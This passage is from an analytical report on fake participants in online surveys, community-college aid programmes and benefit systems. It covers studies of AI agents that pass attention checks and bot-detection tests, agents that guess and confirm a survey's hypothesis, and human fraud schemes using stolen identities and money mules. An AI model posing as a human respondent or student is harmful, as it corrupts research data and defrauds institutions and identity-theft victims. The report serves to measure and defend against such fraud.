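The estimate for Prolific could also be too high. People at home may look things up or paste in text, which participants with a research assistant beside them are less likely to do. If 6% of honest people at home failed the tests, the estimated share of agents on Prolific would be zero. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group was also not statistically significant. Under the same assumption, the estimate for Mechanical Turk would still be 37%, though many of the failures there could come from scripted bots or from people pasting in a chatbot's text.

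This may explain much of the gap between Zhang's 6–20% and Gordon's 1% or less on platforms other than Mechanical Turk. Zhang's tests can also flag people who behave like software. Gordon's team selected participants with high approval ratings, which would tend to exclude new false accounts.

Survey respondents who get help from AI are common. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in July and August 2025 and found signs of AI-written answers from under 10% of respondents on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk, but they found no agents. When they asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they detected no AI use. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a separate pilot on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, though some may have had innocent reasons.

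A person who pastes a chatbot's answer into a survey gives the researcher worse data but still counts correctly as one person, and no false participant receives money. An agent that runs fifty accounts makes both the data and the headcount wrong.

Researchers have also blamed software too readily before. Webb and Tangney reported in 2022 that less than 3% of the responses in their sample came from humans, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Later papers attributed most such poor-quality responses to people.

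Mechanical Turk, the worst platform in these comparisons, announced that it would stop accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

### The dispute over the evidence

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that the debate mixes up three kinds of behaviour:

- People use AI to help with their answers.
- A person gives an agent a link, and the agent completes that survey.
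- Agents live inside a panel, where they hold accounts and take surveys without a person's involvement.

Westwood tested an agent that is given a survey by a person. An agent enrolled in a survey panel would have to do much more, because Prolific and CloudResearch keep a history of each account, check its device and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. Rothschild and colleagues point out that Westwood never tested an agent against these checks.

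They also criticise Westwood and Frederick (2026), a follow-up that used typing speed and pasting to look for AI on one platform. They object that it left out the questionnaire, the sampling method and the analysis, and that its reported rate is probably higher than researchers would see after routine quality controls. Pasting is also a weak sign of an agent, because people also paste answers from a chatbot open in another window.

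They also object, less convincingly, that nobody can verify the central claims because Westwood withheld the code. Westwood published the code that generates the answers and withheld the scripts that enter them into a live survey. Other researchers can therefore check the 99.8% figure, but not how well the agent handles real web pages.

Westwood's main complaint about Gordon's study is that Prolific funded it and has a financial stake in the result. Two of its authors work for Prolific and a third used to advise the company. Westwood, who declined an invitation to collaborate, also told Retraction Watch that outsiders cannot verify the findings because Prolific has not released its detection tool. Rothschild's reply discloses similar ties to Prolific. PNAS, the journal that published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply in May 2026. The journal had given Westwood a prize for the paper a month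 earlier, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026).

The concern about Prolific's closed tool is fair, but Gordon's broad conclusion no longer depends on that tool. Zhang's team, using published tests and a human baseline, also found a low failure rate on Prolific and a very high one on Mechanical Turk.

Nobody has counted the agents that pass every test. Zhang and colleagues think there are few of them, because the only agent that escaped their tests cost more than it could earn. They also think that enrolment procedures on the platforms with low failure rates would probably stop large numbers of agents from joining. Rilla's cheap set-ups weaken the cost argument, although Rilla's team did not try them on Zhang's tests. On enrolment, the review *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* notes that nobody has independently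 validated the platforms' countermeasures under attack.

Westwood has shown that passing an attention check is no longer good evidence that a respondent is human. Gordon and Zhang have made a good case that agents were uncommon on the better panels when they looked. None of these studies followed an agent that joined a panel, kept its account and collected payments over time, so the loss rate from such agents is unknown.

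The effect of a low rate depends on what the agents answer. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 false respondents per poll could have changed which candidate led in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls averaged about 1,600 respondents, so that is roughly 0.6–3% of the sample, close to the rates that Gordon's team found. But so few agents could change the lead only if they all favoured the same candidate, and an operator who only wants the fee has no reason to arrange that.

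Agents can also bias results without being told to. In one experiment, Westwood's agent read about a possible US military strike and said whether it supported the strike. Support was 34 percentage points higher when the target was not a democracy, while the difference was about 9 points in an earlier study of people. The agent usually guessed the hypothesis and tended to give answers that confirmed it. If agents like this made up 1% of a sample, they would raise the 9-point difference by about a quarter of a point. If they made up 40%, roughly the failure rate on Mechanical Turk, the measured difference would be about 19 points.

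### Fabricated answers from people

One of the largest documented survey frauds relied on human labour. In April 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Hampshire announced charges against eight people over false data sold by Op4G and Slice, two market research companies that ran survey panels. A former sales executive accepted the government's account of the scheme in a *Plea Agreement* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2025).

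Executives decided in about 2014 to raise revenue by making up responses. They recruited employees, relatives and friends, whom they called "ants", to take the same surveys repeatedly while posing as different respondents. The companies paid the ants for each survey and sometimes mixed their answers with real ones. Over about six years, this work helped generate roughly 90% of the companies' revenue. By early 2025, the companies had billed clients more than $10 million for tainted work.

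Four defendants had pleaded guilty by August 2026. The most recent was Frank Nappo, a senior leader at both companies, according to WZID's *Rye man pleads guilty in multi-million dollar fraud scheme* (2026). The article reports at least 64 victims, including Google and Seattle Children's Hospital. In the sales executive's case, the parties agreed on a loss of $9.5 million to $25 million and restitution of at least $9.5 million.

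Some clients discarded surveys that arrived too quickly or came repeatedly from one internet address, and many used screening questions, but the fraud continued for about a decade. It unravelled because of a whistleblower who had joined Op4G as chief operating officer in 2022, according to Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026).

David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, used Op4G for a federally funded study of mindfulness. An FBI agent later told him there was no way to know how much of his data was false. His team collected all of it again and found that the main results held. Another team retracted a 2023 study of social media and young adults with cancer because it had lost confidence in the conclusions, although it could not prove that its data were false.

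The provider was padding its own roll, so the panel safeguards that Rothschild and colleagues emphasise did not prevent this. Agents could also do the ants' work for much less. One internal email from 2020 listed a $6 payout for a survey of about five minutes, with a target of 10,000 responses. Getting all of them from ants at that price would have cost $60,000, compared with $5,000 for agents at 50 cents per response.

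### Why surveys that start from addresses are safer

Most of the panels in these studies are opt-in, meaning that people volunteer to join, and false respondents are hard to remove from such a sample afterwards. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* tested three ways of screening 11,114 opt-in respondents from November 2024. Trap questions would have removed 18% of them, a commercial screening system 48%, and a requirement to match a voter file 64%. These rates differ too much for all three to measure the share of false respondents. Many people without a voter-file match are presumably real adults who are not registered to vote.

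Many official surveys avoid much of this problem by drawing a random sample from a list of addresses and inviting only those households. Pew Research Center explains that bad actors cannot select themselves into the sample when the list covers the whole population. If a survey invites one address in 10,000, an operator would have to control the mail at 10,000 addresses to expect a single invitation, whereas one account on an opt-in panel can receive many surveys. Westwood considers address-based surveys likely to be immune to the attack on polls.

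People recruited offline can still answer surveys online. Pew Research Center's earlier *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* compared six sources, including two panels that recruited people offline from random samples of home addresses and surveyed them online.

How a poll recruits respondents can change its results. Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud* describes an opt-in poll in which 20% of respondents under 30 said that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew asked a random sample and found 3%.

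Even with random selection, an invited person can let a chatbot write the answers or give the link to an agent. The answers might be worthless, but they would still come from one real household, and whoever ran the agent or chatbot could not multiply them. A benefit programme cannot use random selection to protect itself because it has to accept applications from anyone who might qualify. A census also gets less protection, since it invites every address.

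## College enrolment and student aid fraud

An operator can make thousands of dollars from a false student, compared with a dollar or two from a false survey respondent, but the student has to stay enrolled for weeks or months. The easiest colleges to join are open-admission colleges, which accept almost anyone with a high school diploma. In the US, most of these are community colleges, public two-year colleges with low fees and many online courses. They serve people with poor grades, little money or a full-time job, so they don't require an interview, entrance exam or reference. An application therefore gives the college very little evidence that the applicant exists.

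### From application to refund

The operator first needs a real person's details. Blake (2026), in *Inside the growing student loan fraud scam*, reports that fraudsters sometimes buy these on the dark web. The details can include a Social Security number, birth date and high school name. The usual targets are people who went straight from high school to work, according to TechSpot's *"Ghost students" stole millions in federal aid* (2026). They have no college record, so the Education Department has nothing to compare a new application with. Prisoners may also not notice a letter from a college. The Justice Department's *Three Women Indicted for Alleged Scheme that Used Prison Inmates’ Identities* describes an alleged scheme to enrol inmates and other victims at a Californian community college and collect nearly $1 million in loans.

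AI can fill in the forms, but it can't supply a Social Security number that matches government records. Blake reports that automated systems submit an application within seconds, while a person might have needed 20 to 30 minutes. A script that doesn't use AI can also be that fast.

The next step is the FAFSA, the federal form used to determine how much aid a student can get. The applicant needs a federal student aid account, which is normally tied to one Social Security number. A purely invented person tends to fail here, which is probably why the recent cases involve stolen identities. One participant told Mwakilishi, a news site for Kenyans abroad, that when applications failed, it was often because technical errors had exposed the applicant's true location.

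Registering for courses requires almost no further proof. An AI agent posing as a student can pick classes with open seats and answer any emails from the college.

Once the course starts, federal rules require the student to do something academic, such as handing in work or joining a class discussion, and logging in is not enough. Colleges often pay out aid within the first few weeks of term, so an operator who wants only one payment doesn't need to keep this up for long. But investigators said that some false students stayed enrolled for several semesters, with coursework allegedly completed to keep the payments coming, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

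Finally, the college takes its tuition and fees out of the aid and refunds the rest to the student. If a student receives $3,700 for the term and owes $700, the refund is $3,000. At a university that charges $6,000 a term, the same aid would leave nothing to refund. Low fees therefore make community colleges more attractive to fraudsters.

The refund has to go into a bank account, and human helpers matter most at this step. TechSpot reports that dozens of Americans opened accounts as money mules, people who receive stolen money and pass it on. In one case, prosecutors allege that the mule kept 30%. On a $3,000 refund that would be $900, probably far more than the operator spent on software.

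### Who does the coursework

At a press conference on October 29, 2026, Assistant Attorney General Colin McDonald said that perpetrators use AI to fill out applications and complete coursework. Some also create "the appearance of a fake student in an online classroom", according to Money Talks News' *‘Operation Ghostbusters’* (2026), which carried a USA TODAY report of the event.

This is a senior prosecutor's general description of how the fraud works. It doesn't cover how many false students used AI, which tools they used, or whether an agent completed a whole course without help. allAfrica describes the charges case by case and mentions no AI in the allegations against any defendant.

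Mwakilishi reports that operators paid Kenyan academic writers relatively small fees to attend online classes and complete assignments for fake students. Many people in Kenya already wrote essays for foreign students, so an operator there had little trouble finding labour.

An agent would add little to such an operator's profit per student. If a $3,000 refund leaves $2,100 after the mule's 30%, and a writer charges $150 for the term's work, the operator keeps $1,950. With an agent that costs $5, the operator keeps $2,095, about 7% more. The fraud was already profitable with human writers. Agents would probably have a larger effect on scale, since an operator with 2,000 false students would otherwise need many writers, any of whom could talk to the police.

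The number of false students matters more when they stay enrolled, because later payments can be larger. Mwakilishi reports that the first payments were small and the bigger profits came from loans of up to $10,000, available after the first semester. If coursework costs almost nothing to complete, an operator has less reason to abandon a false student after one payment.

To collect the first refund, an agent only has to look active, and to keep aid in later terms it usually needs only about a C average. A benchmark that tests whether an agent can earn an A in a course would therefore set a much higher bar than the fraud does. But completing a whole course is harder than completing its assignments separately, because the agent has to notice when the teacher moves a deadline, respond to comments on a draft and stay in character for fifteen weeks. It could also fail if the course requires even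 one supervised exam in a testing centre.

The experiments with survey agents don't show whether agents could stay enrolled in a college course long enough to collect a student aid refund, because each session lasted minutes rather than months. A convincing test would enrol agents in several real online courses, with the colleges' consent but without telling the teachers which students were agents, and count how many were still enrolled on the day refunds went out.

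### What the numbers count

Officials have published many figures about ghost students, and news reports often put them side by side as if they measured the same thing.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 31.4% | Applications to California's 116 community colleges in 2024 that were identified as fraudulent |
| About $3 million and $10 million | State and federal money lost in California as a result |
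| Nearly 150,000 | Suspect identities that the Education Department found on aid forms, announced in June 2025 |
| Almost $90 million | The department's estimate of losses to fraudulent claims in recent years |
| More than $32 million | Losses that the FBI has identified in similar schemes |
| 830,840 | Federal student aid accounts that investigators call potentially fraudulent |
| Nearly $130 million | Money associated with those accounts |
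| More than $200 million | Suspected value of the wider fraud |

In the Californian figures, which Blake takes from ABC News, losses were small relative to the number of attempts. There were about 46 false applications for every 100 genuine ones in 2024. The $10 million lost equals only about 2,700 first-term instalments of a maximum Pell Grant, or 23 per college. Evidently, either colleges stopped most of the false applicants before they received money, or the applicants gave up.

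The 31.4% also depends on how well colleges detect fraud, and it can be corrected in the same way as the failed survey tests earlier. If colleges flagged 5% of genuine applications by mistake and caught 90% of false ones, the true share of false applications would be 31%. If they flagged 10% of genuine applications and caught every false one, the true share would be 24%, which is still very high.

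The Education Department's count of 150,000 identities comes from current aid forms, while its $90 million figure covers aid already paid out in earlier years. So dividing $90 million by 150,000, which gives $600, does not produce the average loss for any group of students.

In November 2026 the head of the FBI's criminal division said the bureau knew of 830,000 fraudulent accounts used to steal more than $130 million, according to ABC News' *'It's appalling': Feds ramp up investigations of 'ghost student' fraud* (2026). Both figures seem to describe the same group of accounts, for an average of about $157 each. Yet one fraudster applied for about $10,000 in loans in a single victim's name.

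The obvious explanation is that most of the accounts never received anything. Two sets of payments give a rough idea of what a successful one is worth. A defendant in Virginia allegedly received about $1.44 million in more than 700 deposits, or roughly $2,000 each. TechSpot cites another person who received more than $1 million linked to more than 300 false student accounts, or about $3,300 each. If the whole $130 million went to accounts of a given value, the number that paid out would be:

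| Money from each account that paid | Accounts that paid | Share of 830,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 65,000 | 7.8% |
| $3,300 | 39,000 | 4.7% |
| $10,000 | 13,000 | 1.6% |

So perhaps one account in 13 to one in 60 was ever paid, or about 2% to 8%. In the earlier example, a false student who cost $200 needed a success rate of about 5% to break even. Real operators probably made a profit at these rates, because an account that fails at the aid form costs much less than one that completes a term of coursework.

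All of this depends on what the $130 million represents, and official descriptions differ. The FBI official told ABC News that the accounts had been used to steal it. Three weeks earlier, TechSpot reported the Justice Department's estimate that losses would be close to $130 million if every one of the accounts was a ghost student. The same officials had identified only $32 million in losses, although they believed the true total was "substantially higher". The FBI official's statement may reflect three more weeks of investigation, or it may loosely describe the same estimate.

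The $157 average has other problems. Some of the accounts may belong to real students, and investigators may have found others soon after they were created, before the operators could use them. The $10,000 is one fraudster's request, and a typical request could be smaller. The average also can't be used to tell whether a check by a college, the department or a bank stopped the unpaid accounts.

The number of accounts also does not prove that AI made them, because an organised group, or several small ones, could have created them without any automation. If completing an application by hand takes 25 minutes, 830,000 accounts would take about 346,000 hours, or 35 people working full time for five years.

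The largest estimates of losses are also the least precise. ABC News reports that, according to officials, the fraud costs the federal government hundreds of millions of dollars each year. McDonald told reporters that it had gone on since at least 2021, "potentially reaching several hundred million dollars lost". If he meant the total since 2021, the annual loss would be under $100 million, which contradicts the figure ABC News reports. Neither estimate comes with a published method.

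Even the higher claim, a loss of $300 million a year, would be 0.25% of the roughly $120 billion the federal government provides annually in student grants, loans and work-study pay. That share is far smaller than the third of applications that California flagged.

### Operation Ghostbusters

The FBI's figures come from a federal investigation called Operation Ghostbusters. It began when the Education Department's inspector general noticed odd patterns in student aid data and referred them to the FBI's office in Richmond, Virginia. According to TechSpot, FBI agents then counted the suspect accounts and traced the proceeds to banks and cryptocurrency wallets. Officials haven't published the patterns that prompted the referral. By November 2026 the FBI had 47 investigations open.

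The Justice Department announced the first charges on October 29. ABC News' *Feds charge 5 people as part of alleged sprawling 'ghost students' probe* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse five people of taking a combined $2.9 million, together with foreign nationals. allAfrica gives the details of the three cases:

- In New Jersey, three defendants allegedly conspired with people in Kenya to obtain more than $1 million. Prosecutors say that they received the money in American bank accounts, kept a share and sent the rest to associates linked to a supposed safari company.
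- In Virginia, a Kenyan national allegedly received the 700 deposits and helped to move at least $1.3 million through accounts in the US and Kenya.
- In Nebraska, a Kenyan national faces five counts of theft of government money and five of aggravated identity theft. Prosecutors allege that he used stolen identities between November 2025 and May 2026, kept 30% of the proceeds and sent the rest to associates in Kenya.

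The Nebraska defendant has pleaded not guilty. The New Jersey defendants had not entered pleas when the Justice Department announced the charges. The Virginia indictment was still sealed that day, but Potomac Local News' *Northern Virginia man accused of stealing $1.4M* (2026) reported the accusation a day later.

Data analysis started the investigation, but the defendant's roommate exposed the alleged scheme in Nebraska. According to court records cited by ABC News, he went to the authorities in April after the defendant allegedly tried to recruit him. AI agents can replace the essay writers, but an operator still needs somebody to receive the refunds.

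The alleged conspirators in Kenya are harder for American prosecutors to reach. In October, the Justice Department announced the seizure of more than $750,000 in cryptocurrency, its first such seizure in Kenya. In early December, Kenyan police arrested five people over an alleged $1.8 million scheme and took more than 30 digital devices, three vehicles and $16,000 in cash, according to *Operation Ghostbusters* (McClallen, 2026). Investigators say the money passed through mule accounts and cryptocurrency before the suspects invested it in vehicles, land and other property. Investigators might eventually learn from the devices how much of the work AI did.

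ABC News describes the three American cases as apparently unrelated schemes, so many small groups may be using similar methods, even though the word "network" in official statements may suggest one large organisation. The amounts are not especially large for student aid fraud. The Justice Department's *Two Detroiters Charged with Stealing Over $12 Million* concerns two defendants accused of separate schemes worth over four times as much as the first five Ghostbusters defendants allegedly took.

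### Seats, debts and teachers' time

False students can harm real students by taking their places in classes. If ten of the 40 students in an online biology class are false and the college removes them in the third week, the ten real students who would have taken those places may already have made other plans. They might have to wait a term for a course they need to graduate. This harm depends on how many false students register, so it could be serious even if the college loses no money.

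The financial adviser Kevin Thompson told Blake that he did not see the fraud materially affecting most students or their access to loans. He is probably right about the loans, because Pell Grants and federal loans do not come from a fixed pool. But class seats are limited, and a popular class can fill up within hours.

A victim of identity theft can end up with a student loan in their name. Tony Rice, a cybersecurity worker in Wisconsin, learned from an investigator in Nebraska that somebody had enrolled him in college. He then had to get about $10,000 in student loans removed from his record or pay them back. Rice told ABC News that the loan had started in December and he expected it to damage his credit by February. Blake reports that some victims find out only when a loan appears on their credit report or a lender tells them they are behind on payments.

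Teachers have to sort the fake students from the real ones. In the first weeks of an online course, a student who hands in nothing could be fake, or could be a single parent whose laptop has broken. Spending five minutes checking on each of 200 online students takes a teacher about 17 hours. Agents make this harder. Teachers could drop everyone who was silent when fake students did no work, but an agent can hand in passable essays that the teacher has to mark. Real students also use chatbots, so text that seems AI-written is poor evidence that a student is fake.

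### Screening applicants

In June 2025 the Education Department told colleges to check the identity of some first-time aid applicants for the summer term. About 125,000 students had to show a valid government photo ID, in person or on live video. The rule was a stopgap while the department built the permanent screening system described earlier, which started in April 2026.

A live check should be good at stopping the kind of fraud in these cases, since someone in Nairobi with a stolen Social Security number can't show the victim's face on camera. It is unclear whether it has reduced losses. The alleged thefts in Nebraska began five months after the June 2025 rule and continued until around the time the new screening started, but the rule covered only one summer, so they don't show that it failed. The department claims to have prevented $1 billion in theft in 2025, but that is evidence about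 attempts rather than losses.

Investigators also recommended that the department disable those accounts in September and October 2026. That would stop further payments, but the investigators had identified the accounts only as potentially fraudulent. If 2% belonged to real students, disabling all of them would lock out about 16,600 people.

California's colleges also use detection software, such as LightLeap from N2N Services, to screen applications before anyone fills in an aid form. Screening this early protects class seats as well as aid money. The low losses in 2024 suggest that the state's defences worked fairly well overall, but they don't show how much the software contributed, because aid officers, teachers and federal checks also stopped fake students.

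The No Aid for Ghost Students Act would make federal screening permanent. The House passed it 249 to 172 in June 2026, but it had not become law by the end of November. As Blake describes the bill, the department would have to check every aid form for reasonable suspicion of identity fraud and alert the applicant and the colleges listed on the form. A college could not pay a flagged applicant until it had verified their identity in person or by live video. Colleges' aid offices would therefore bear much of the cost, including at community colleges, which have little money to spare.

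How many real students such checks would stop depends heavily on how common fraud is. Suppose a screen catches 90% of false applicants and wrongly flags 3% of real ones. The table shows what happens with 100,000 applications:

| Share of applications that are false | False applicants flagged | Real applicants flagged | Real people among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.4%, as in California | 28,260 | 2,058 | 7% |
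| 2% | 1,800 | 2,940 | 62% |

The screen that works well in California would mostly flag real people in a place with little fraud. In the case where 2% of applicants are false, if one in ten of the real applicants it flagged gave up when asked for documents, 294 students would lose their aid. If only 5% of the false applicants it flagged would have passed the later checks, the screen would prevent 90 payments. A fair assessment would compare those two numbers, but the department's figures for fraud prevented leave out the students who lose aid.

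Measurements of the students lost would be better than this arithmetic, but officials have published little. TechSpot mentions concerns that automated checks wrongly flag real students, and a finance expert told Blake that another round of identity checks can delay a student's aid, but neither gives a rate. The department could produce one fairly easily by following a random sample of flagged applicants and finding out how many later proved who they were, how many gave up, and how many of those who gave up were real students. Real students who give up are the hardest to count because, on paper, they look the same as fraudsters who have moved on to another college.

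Live checks also don't prevent fraud with rented identities. Inside Higher Ed reported that federal authorities had accused a Maryland man of fraudulently obtaining aid between 2005 and 2021 for participants at eight or more universities. The participants were real people who, according to the affidavit, did not intend to earn a degree. If face checks make stolen identities harder to use, operators may recruit people like these and could use agents to do their coursework.

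## Unemployment and health insurance benefits claimed under false identities

A false student usually has to wait until a few weeks into term for a refund, which gives the college time to look more closely. Some programmes approve remote applications first and check them later, because people without an income or health insurance can't easily wait. When American states did this with unemployment benefits during the pandemic, fraudsters took about a tenth of the money. The federal health insurance marketplace also did this, and government auditors got nearly all of their invented applicants approved, but a fraudster who did the same would have received no cash.

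### Unemployment benefits in the pandemic

States normally check unemployment claims against employers' wage records. In 2020, Congress added four emergency programmes to regular unemployment insurance, and states had to pay record numbers of people quickly. According to GAO, this demand and the need for speed heightened the risk of fraud.

Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023) explains that the new rules also let people claim without any documents for lost self-employment earnings or for a job they had been about to start. Self-employed people have no employer to report their wages, so states had little to check these claims against. A fraudster with a stolen name, birth date and Social Security number no longer needed a matching work history. According to the think tank AEI, California tied 95% of its confirmed fraudulent payments to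 Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, the programme that covered the self-employed.

Each state also ran its own system, so an operator could try one stolen identity in several states. The Labor Department responded by promoting a shared database for comparing claims. Government Executive reported in 2023 that all 53 state and territorial systems used it.

Fraudsters did all this without AI agents. The emergency programmes ended in September 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An official notice carried by Newsroom America in October 2026 describes a Pennsylvania man who was sentenced to ten years in prison for filing more than 500 claims under stolen identities. He must repay $3.18 million, or up to about $6,400 per claim. At half an hour each, 500 applications would take one person about six weeks. At $25 an hour, the labour would cost $6,250, or 0.2% of what he must repay,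 so an agent that filled in the forms for free would hardly have changed the profit.

### How much fraudsters took

GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates that fraud cost $100 billion to $135 billion from April 2020 to May 2023, or 11% to 15% of all benefits. By comparison, the highest official figure for ghost students is about 0.25% of federal student aid.

GAO had used an earlier, simpler method in February 2023. It applied the low end of the Labor Department's estimated fraud rate for the regular programme to the emergency programmes as well, which gave just over $60 billion. GAO warned that such extrapolation has inherent limitations. One problem is that the emergency programmes had weaker checks.

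For the later estimate, GAO reviewed a sample of payments and matched the details to other federal databases. It filled gaps in the data through imputation, which estimates missing information from similar cases. It also built a statistical model of claims and economic conditions, presumably to help fill those gaps. The range uses a 95% confidence interval to account for sampling error.

Government Executive reports that the Labor Department objected to the sampling and replied that GAO's model "likely overestimates the level of fraud," but did not dispute that fraud had been rampant. GAO stood by its estimate.

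A confidence interval for sampling error doesn't correct for payments that reviewers misclassify. Suppose they judged 13% of sampled payments fraudulent, but wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones. The correction used earlier for survey tests would put the true rate at about 10%, or $92 billion. If they instead flagged no honest payments but missed a fifth of the fraudulent ones, the true rate would be about 16%, or $144 billion. GAO says it used several data sources and validity checks to account for this uncertainty.

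Other estimates count different things. Several come from the Labor Department's inspector general, DOL OIG (2026), including one from an audit described by The Washington Times (2025). The highest is on a House Ways and Means Committee page, which attributes it to outside experts. Except for GAO's range, the percentages in the table are calculated from the $888 billion total in Bloomberg Tax's *Labor Watchdog Finds $912 Million in Unpaid Unemployment Funds*.

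| Estimate | Share of all benefits | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $60 billion | 7% | Fraud, at the regular programme's lowest likely rate | GAO, February 2023 |
| More than $76 billion | 9% | Money stolen by fraudsters | DOL OIG |
| $100–135 billion | 11–15% | Fraud in all programmes | GAO, September 2023 |
| $118.1 billion | 13% | Overpayments in three federal programmes | The Washington Times |
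| At least $191 billion | 22% | All improper payments | DOL OIG |
| $400 billion | 45% | Fraud, according to outside experts | House Ways and Means Committee |

Overpayments and improper payments include honest mistakes, so the $118.1 billion and $191 billion figures are not estimates of fraud. The $400 billion estimate is hard to believe because it is more than twice the inspector general's minimum for improper payments of every kind. The other three estimates run from 7% to 15%, and the lowest is probably too low because it doesn't account for the weaker checks. Not all of the fraudulent payments went to false participants, since unemployment fraud also includes real people who kept claiming after they found work.

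### How little came back

By May 2023, states had identified $5.3 billion in fraudulent payments and recovered $1.2 billion, about 1% of GAO's estimate. The 2025 audit put recoveries at 4% of the stolen money, and in March 2026 a congressman citing Labor Department data put them at 5% (The Washington Times, 2026). Bloomberg Tax reports that the department returned about $4.4 billion to the Treasury in June 2025. That would be 3% to 4% of GAO's range, or 6% of the inspector general's $76 billion, so the recent figures roughly agree.

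State records of overpayments are much less consistent. In 2021, California announced $11 billion in confirmed fraud, nearly all of it in Pandemic Unemployment Assistance. Yet AEI points out that a Labor Department letter lists only $43 million in overpayments that the state identified in that programme. Colorado, with a sixth of California's labour force, identified 55 times as much.

Prosecutors have also reached only a small part of the fraud. DOL OIG counts 2,300 people charged and 1,800 convictions. If everyone charged had taken as much as the Pennsylvania man, the total would be $7.3 billion, less than a tenth of the $76 billion, and most probably took less. In its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), DOL OIG asks lawmakers to extend the time limit for prosecuting the rest.

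States paid many claimants through prepaid debit cards, and the inspector general warned in March 2026 that hundreds of millions of dollars remained on unused cards. MyChesCo's *Labor Department Moves to Freeze Pandemic UI Fraud Funds* reports that federal officials later told banks to freeze suspect card accounts until December 31, 2026, so that the money would not pass to state unclaimed-property systems. The Washington Times reports that some banks had tried to return money but didn't know whom to ask, and feared liability if they froze an account.

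### GAO's invented applicants

Most states use the federal marketplace, where people can buy subsidised health insurance through HealthCare.gov, approved private websites or a broker. GAO invented 20 people to test the marketplace's checks. In October 2024 it applied for coverage for four of them, two through HealthCare.gov and two by phone through brokers, using Social Security numbers that the government had never issued and incomes low enough for a subsidy. It then applied for 2025 coverage for all 20. Investigators acted like ordinary customers, and when the marketplace asked for proof, they sometimes made counterfeit documents with publicly available software.

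Both online applicants failed the first identity check, because HealthCare.gov asks questions based on the applicant's credit report and an invented person doesn't have one. The marketplace cleared them after GAO sent fictitious identity documents. Nobody asked the other two applicants, who applied through brokers, for identity documents. The brokers' software flagged their Social Security numbers, but the brokers phoned the marketplace's call centre, without the applicants on the line, and got both applications accepted.

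The marketplace asked three of the four applicants for more documents, such as proof of income or citizenship. GAO mostly ignored these requests, but the deadlines fell after the end of the year, so coverage for November and December went ahead. In one case, the marketplace said it had confirmed the applicant's income from documents GAO had never sent.

All four applicants received fully subsidised insurance, which cost the government about $2,350 a month in total. For 2025, the marketplace approved 19 of the 20 applications, and GAO abandoned the other when the broker stopped replying. The marketplace later cancelled one enrolment for lack of citizenship documents. The remaining 18 applicants still had coverage in September 2025, at a total cost of more than $10,000 a month, or about $560 each.

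GAO's tests for 2014 to 2016 had similar results, well before AI could produce a convincing identity document. CMS, the agency that runs the marketplace, acknowledged those findings in a 2018 assessment but still rated the risk of fraudulent documents as low. Until August 2025, people who said they had a low income could enrol outside the normal season without first proving their income, and GAO's four applicants used this route in 2024. GAO's *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026) still described the 2024 test as ongoing in July.

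GAO warns that the results can't be generalised to everyone enrolled. They concern how likely the marketplace is to approve an invented applicant. Even if GAO's 20 attempts were a random sample of such attempts, the true approval rate could be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%. The share of enrollees who are invented also depends on how many people apply under invented identities. If one applicant in 10,000 were invented and the marketplace approved everyone, 0.01% of enrollees would be invented.

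GAO also searched marketplace records for suspicious Social Security numbers. For 2023, about 58,000 numbers with subsidised coverage, or 0.42%, matched death records. Some of these people died after enrolling, but about 7,000 had died before. Another 19,000 matched on the number alone, with a different name and birth date, which could indicate an invented identity. More than 29,000 numbers had over a year's worth of coverage in 2023, and one appeared on more than 125 policies. CMS doesn't block a second enrolment under the same number, because the second applicant may be its real owner.

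These counts include typing errors and may also miss invented people. A Social Security number that the government never issued has no death record, and an operator who uses each number only once won't create duplicates. Reconciling subsidies on tax returns should catch more invented people, but GAO found no sign that this had happened for over $21 billion of 2023 subsidies, about 32% of the total for enrollees who gave a Social Security number. Many of the enrollees with unreconciled subsidies may be real people who qualified but didn't file. An invented enrollee will never file, and the government has nobody to bill for repayment.

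More recent figures don't show how many enrollees are invented either. *Trump administration boots 189,000 deceased, duplicate enrollees off ACA subsidies* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the government ended subsidies worth $738 million a year for 189,000 people in October 2026. That number combines dead people with living people who already had public insurance through Medicaid or Medicare. Rising premiums also forced many people to give up their insurance, according to *Kennedy, Oz Contend Fraud Crackdown, Not Skyrocketing Prices, Led Millions To Leave* (Appleby, 2026), although the administration attributes a large fall in enrolment almost entirely to its fraud crackdown.

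### Approved but not paid

Weak checks don't always make fraud profitable. A state sends unemployment benefit to the person who claimed it, so a fraudster whose claim succeeds can usually collect the money. The marketplace subsidy goes to an insurer, so an outsider who copied GAO's test would get only an insurance policy for a person who doesn't exist. In the earlier formula, the success rate s would be about 95% but the payment b would be zero, so every attempt would lose money, however little an agent cost.

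A policy could still be valuable to somebody who needs treatment and can't get insurance under their own name. But that person needs only one policy and has to see a doctor to benefit from it, so they have little reason to invent a thousand enrollees.

The government loses the subsidy either way, and the brokers who can profit already work in the enrolment system. They earn $5 to $30 a month per person, according to ASPE, a research office in the US health department. GAO's 18 enrollees would therefore have earned a broker between $90 and $540 a month, while costing the government more than $10,000. A dishonest broker can also enrol real people without their consent.

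### What AI agents would change

Inspectors general have begun to warn about AI, though mostly in general terms. In September 2026, Chad Bungard, chief strategy officer in the Social Security Administration's inspector general's office, said that "the criminals are looking towards AI to commit fraud" and that the government was looking to AI to fight fraud too (Graham, 2026, *AI 'is changing the game' in fraud threats and prevention efforts*). His remark shows official concern but doesn't indicate how many cases there are.

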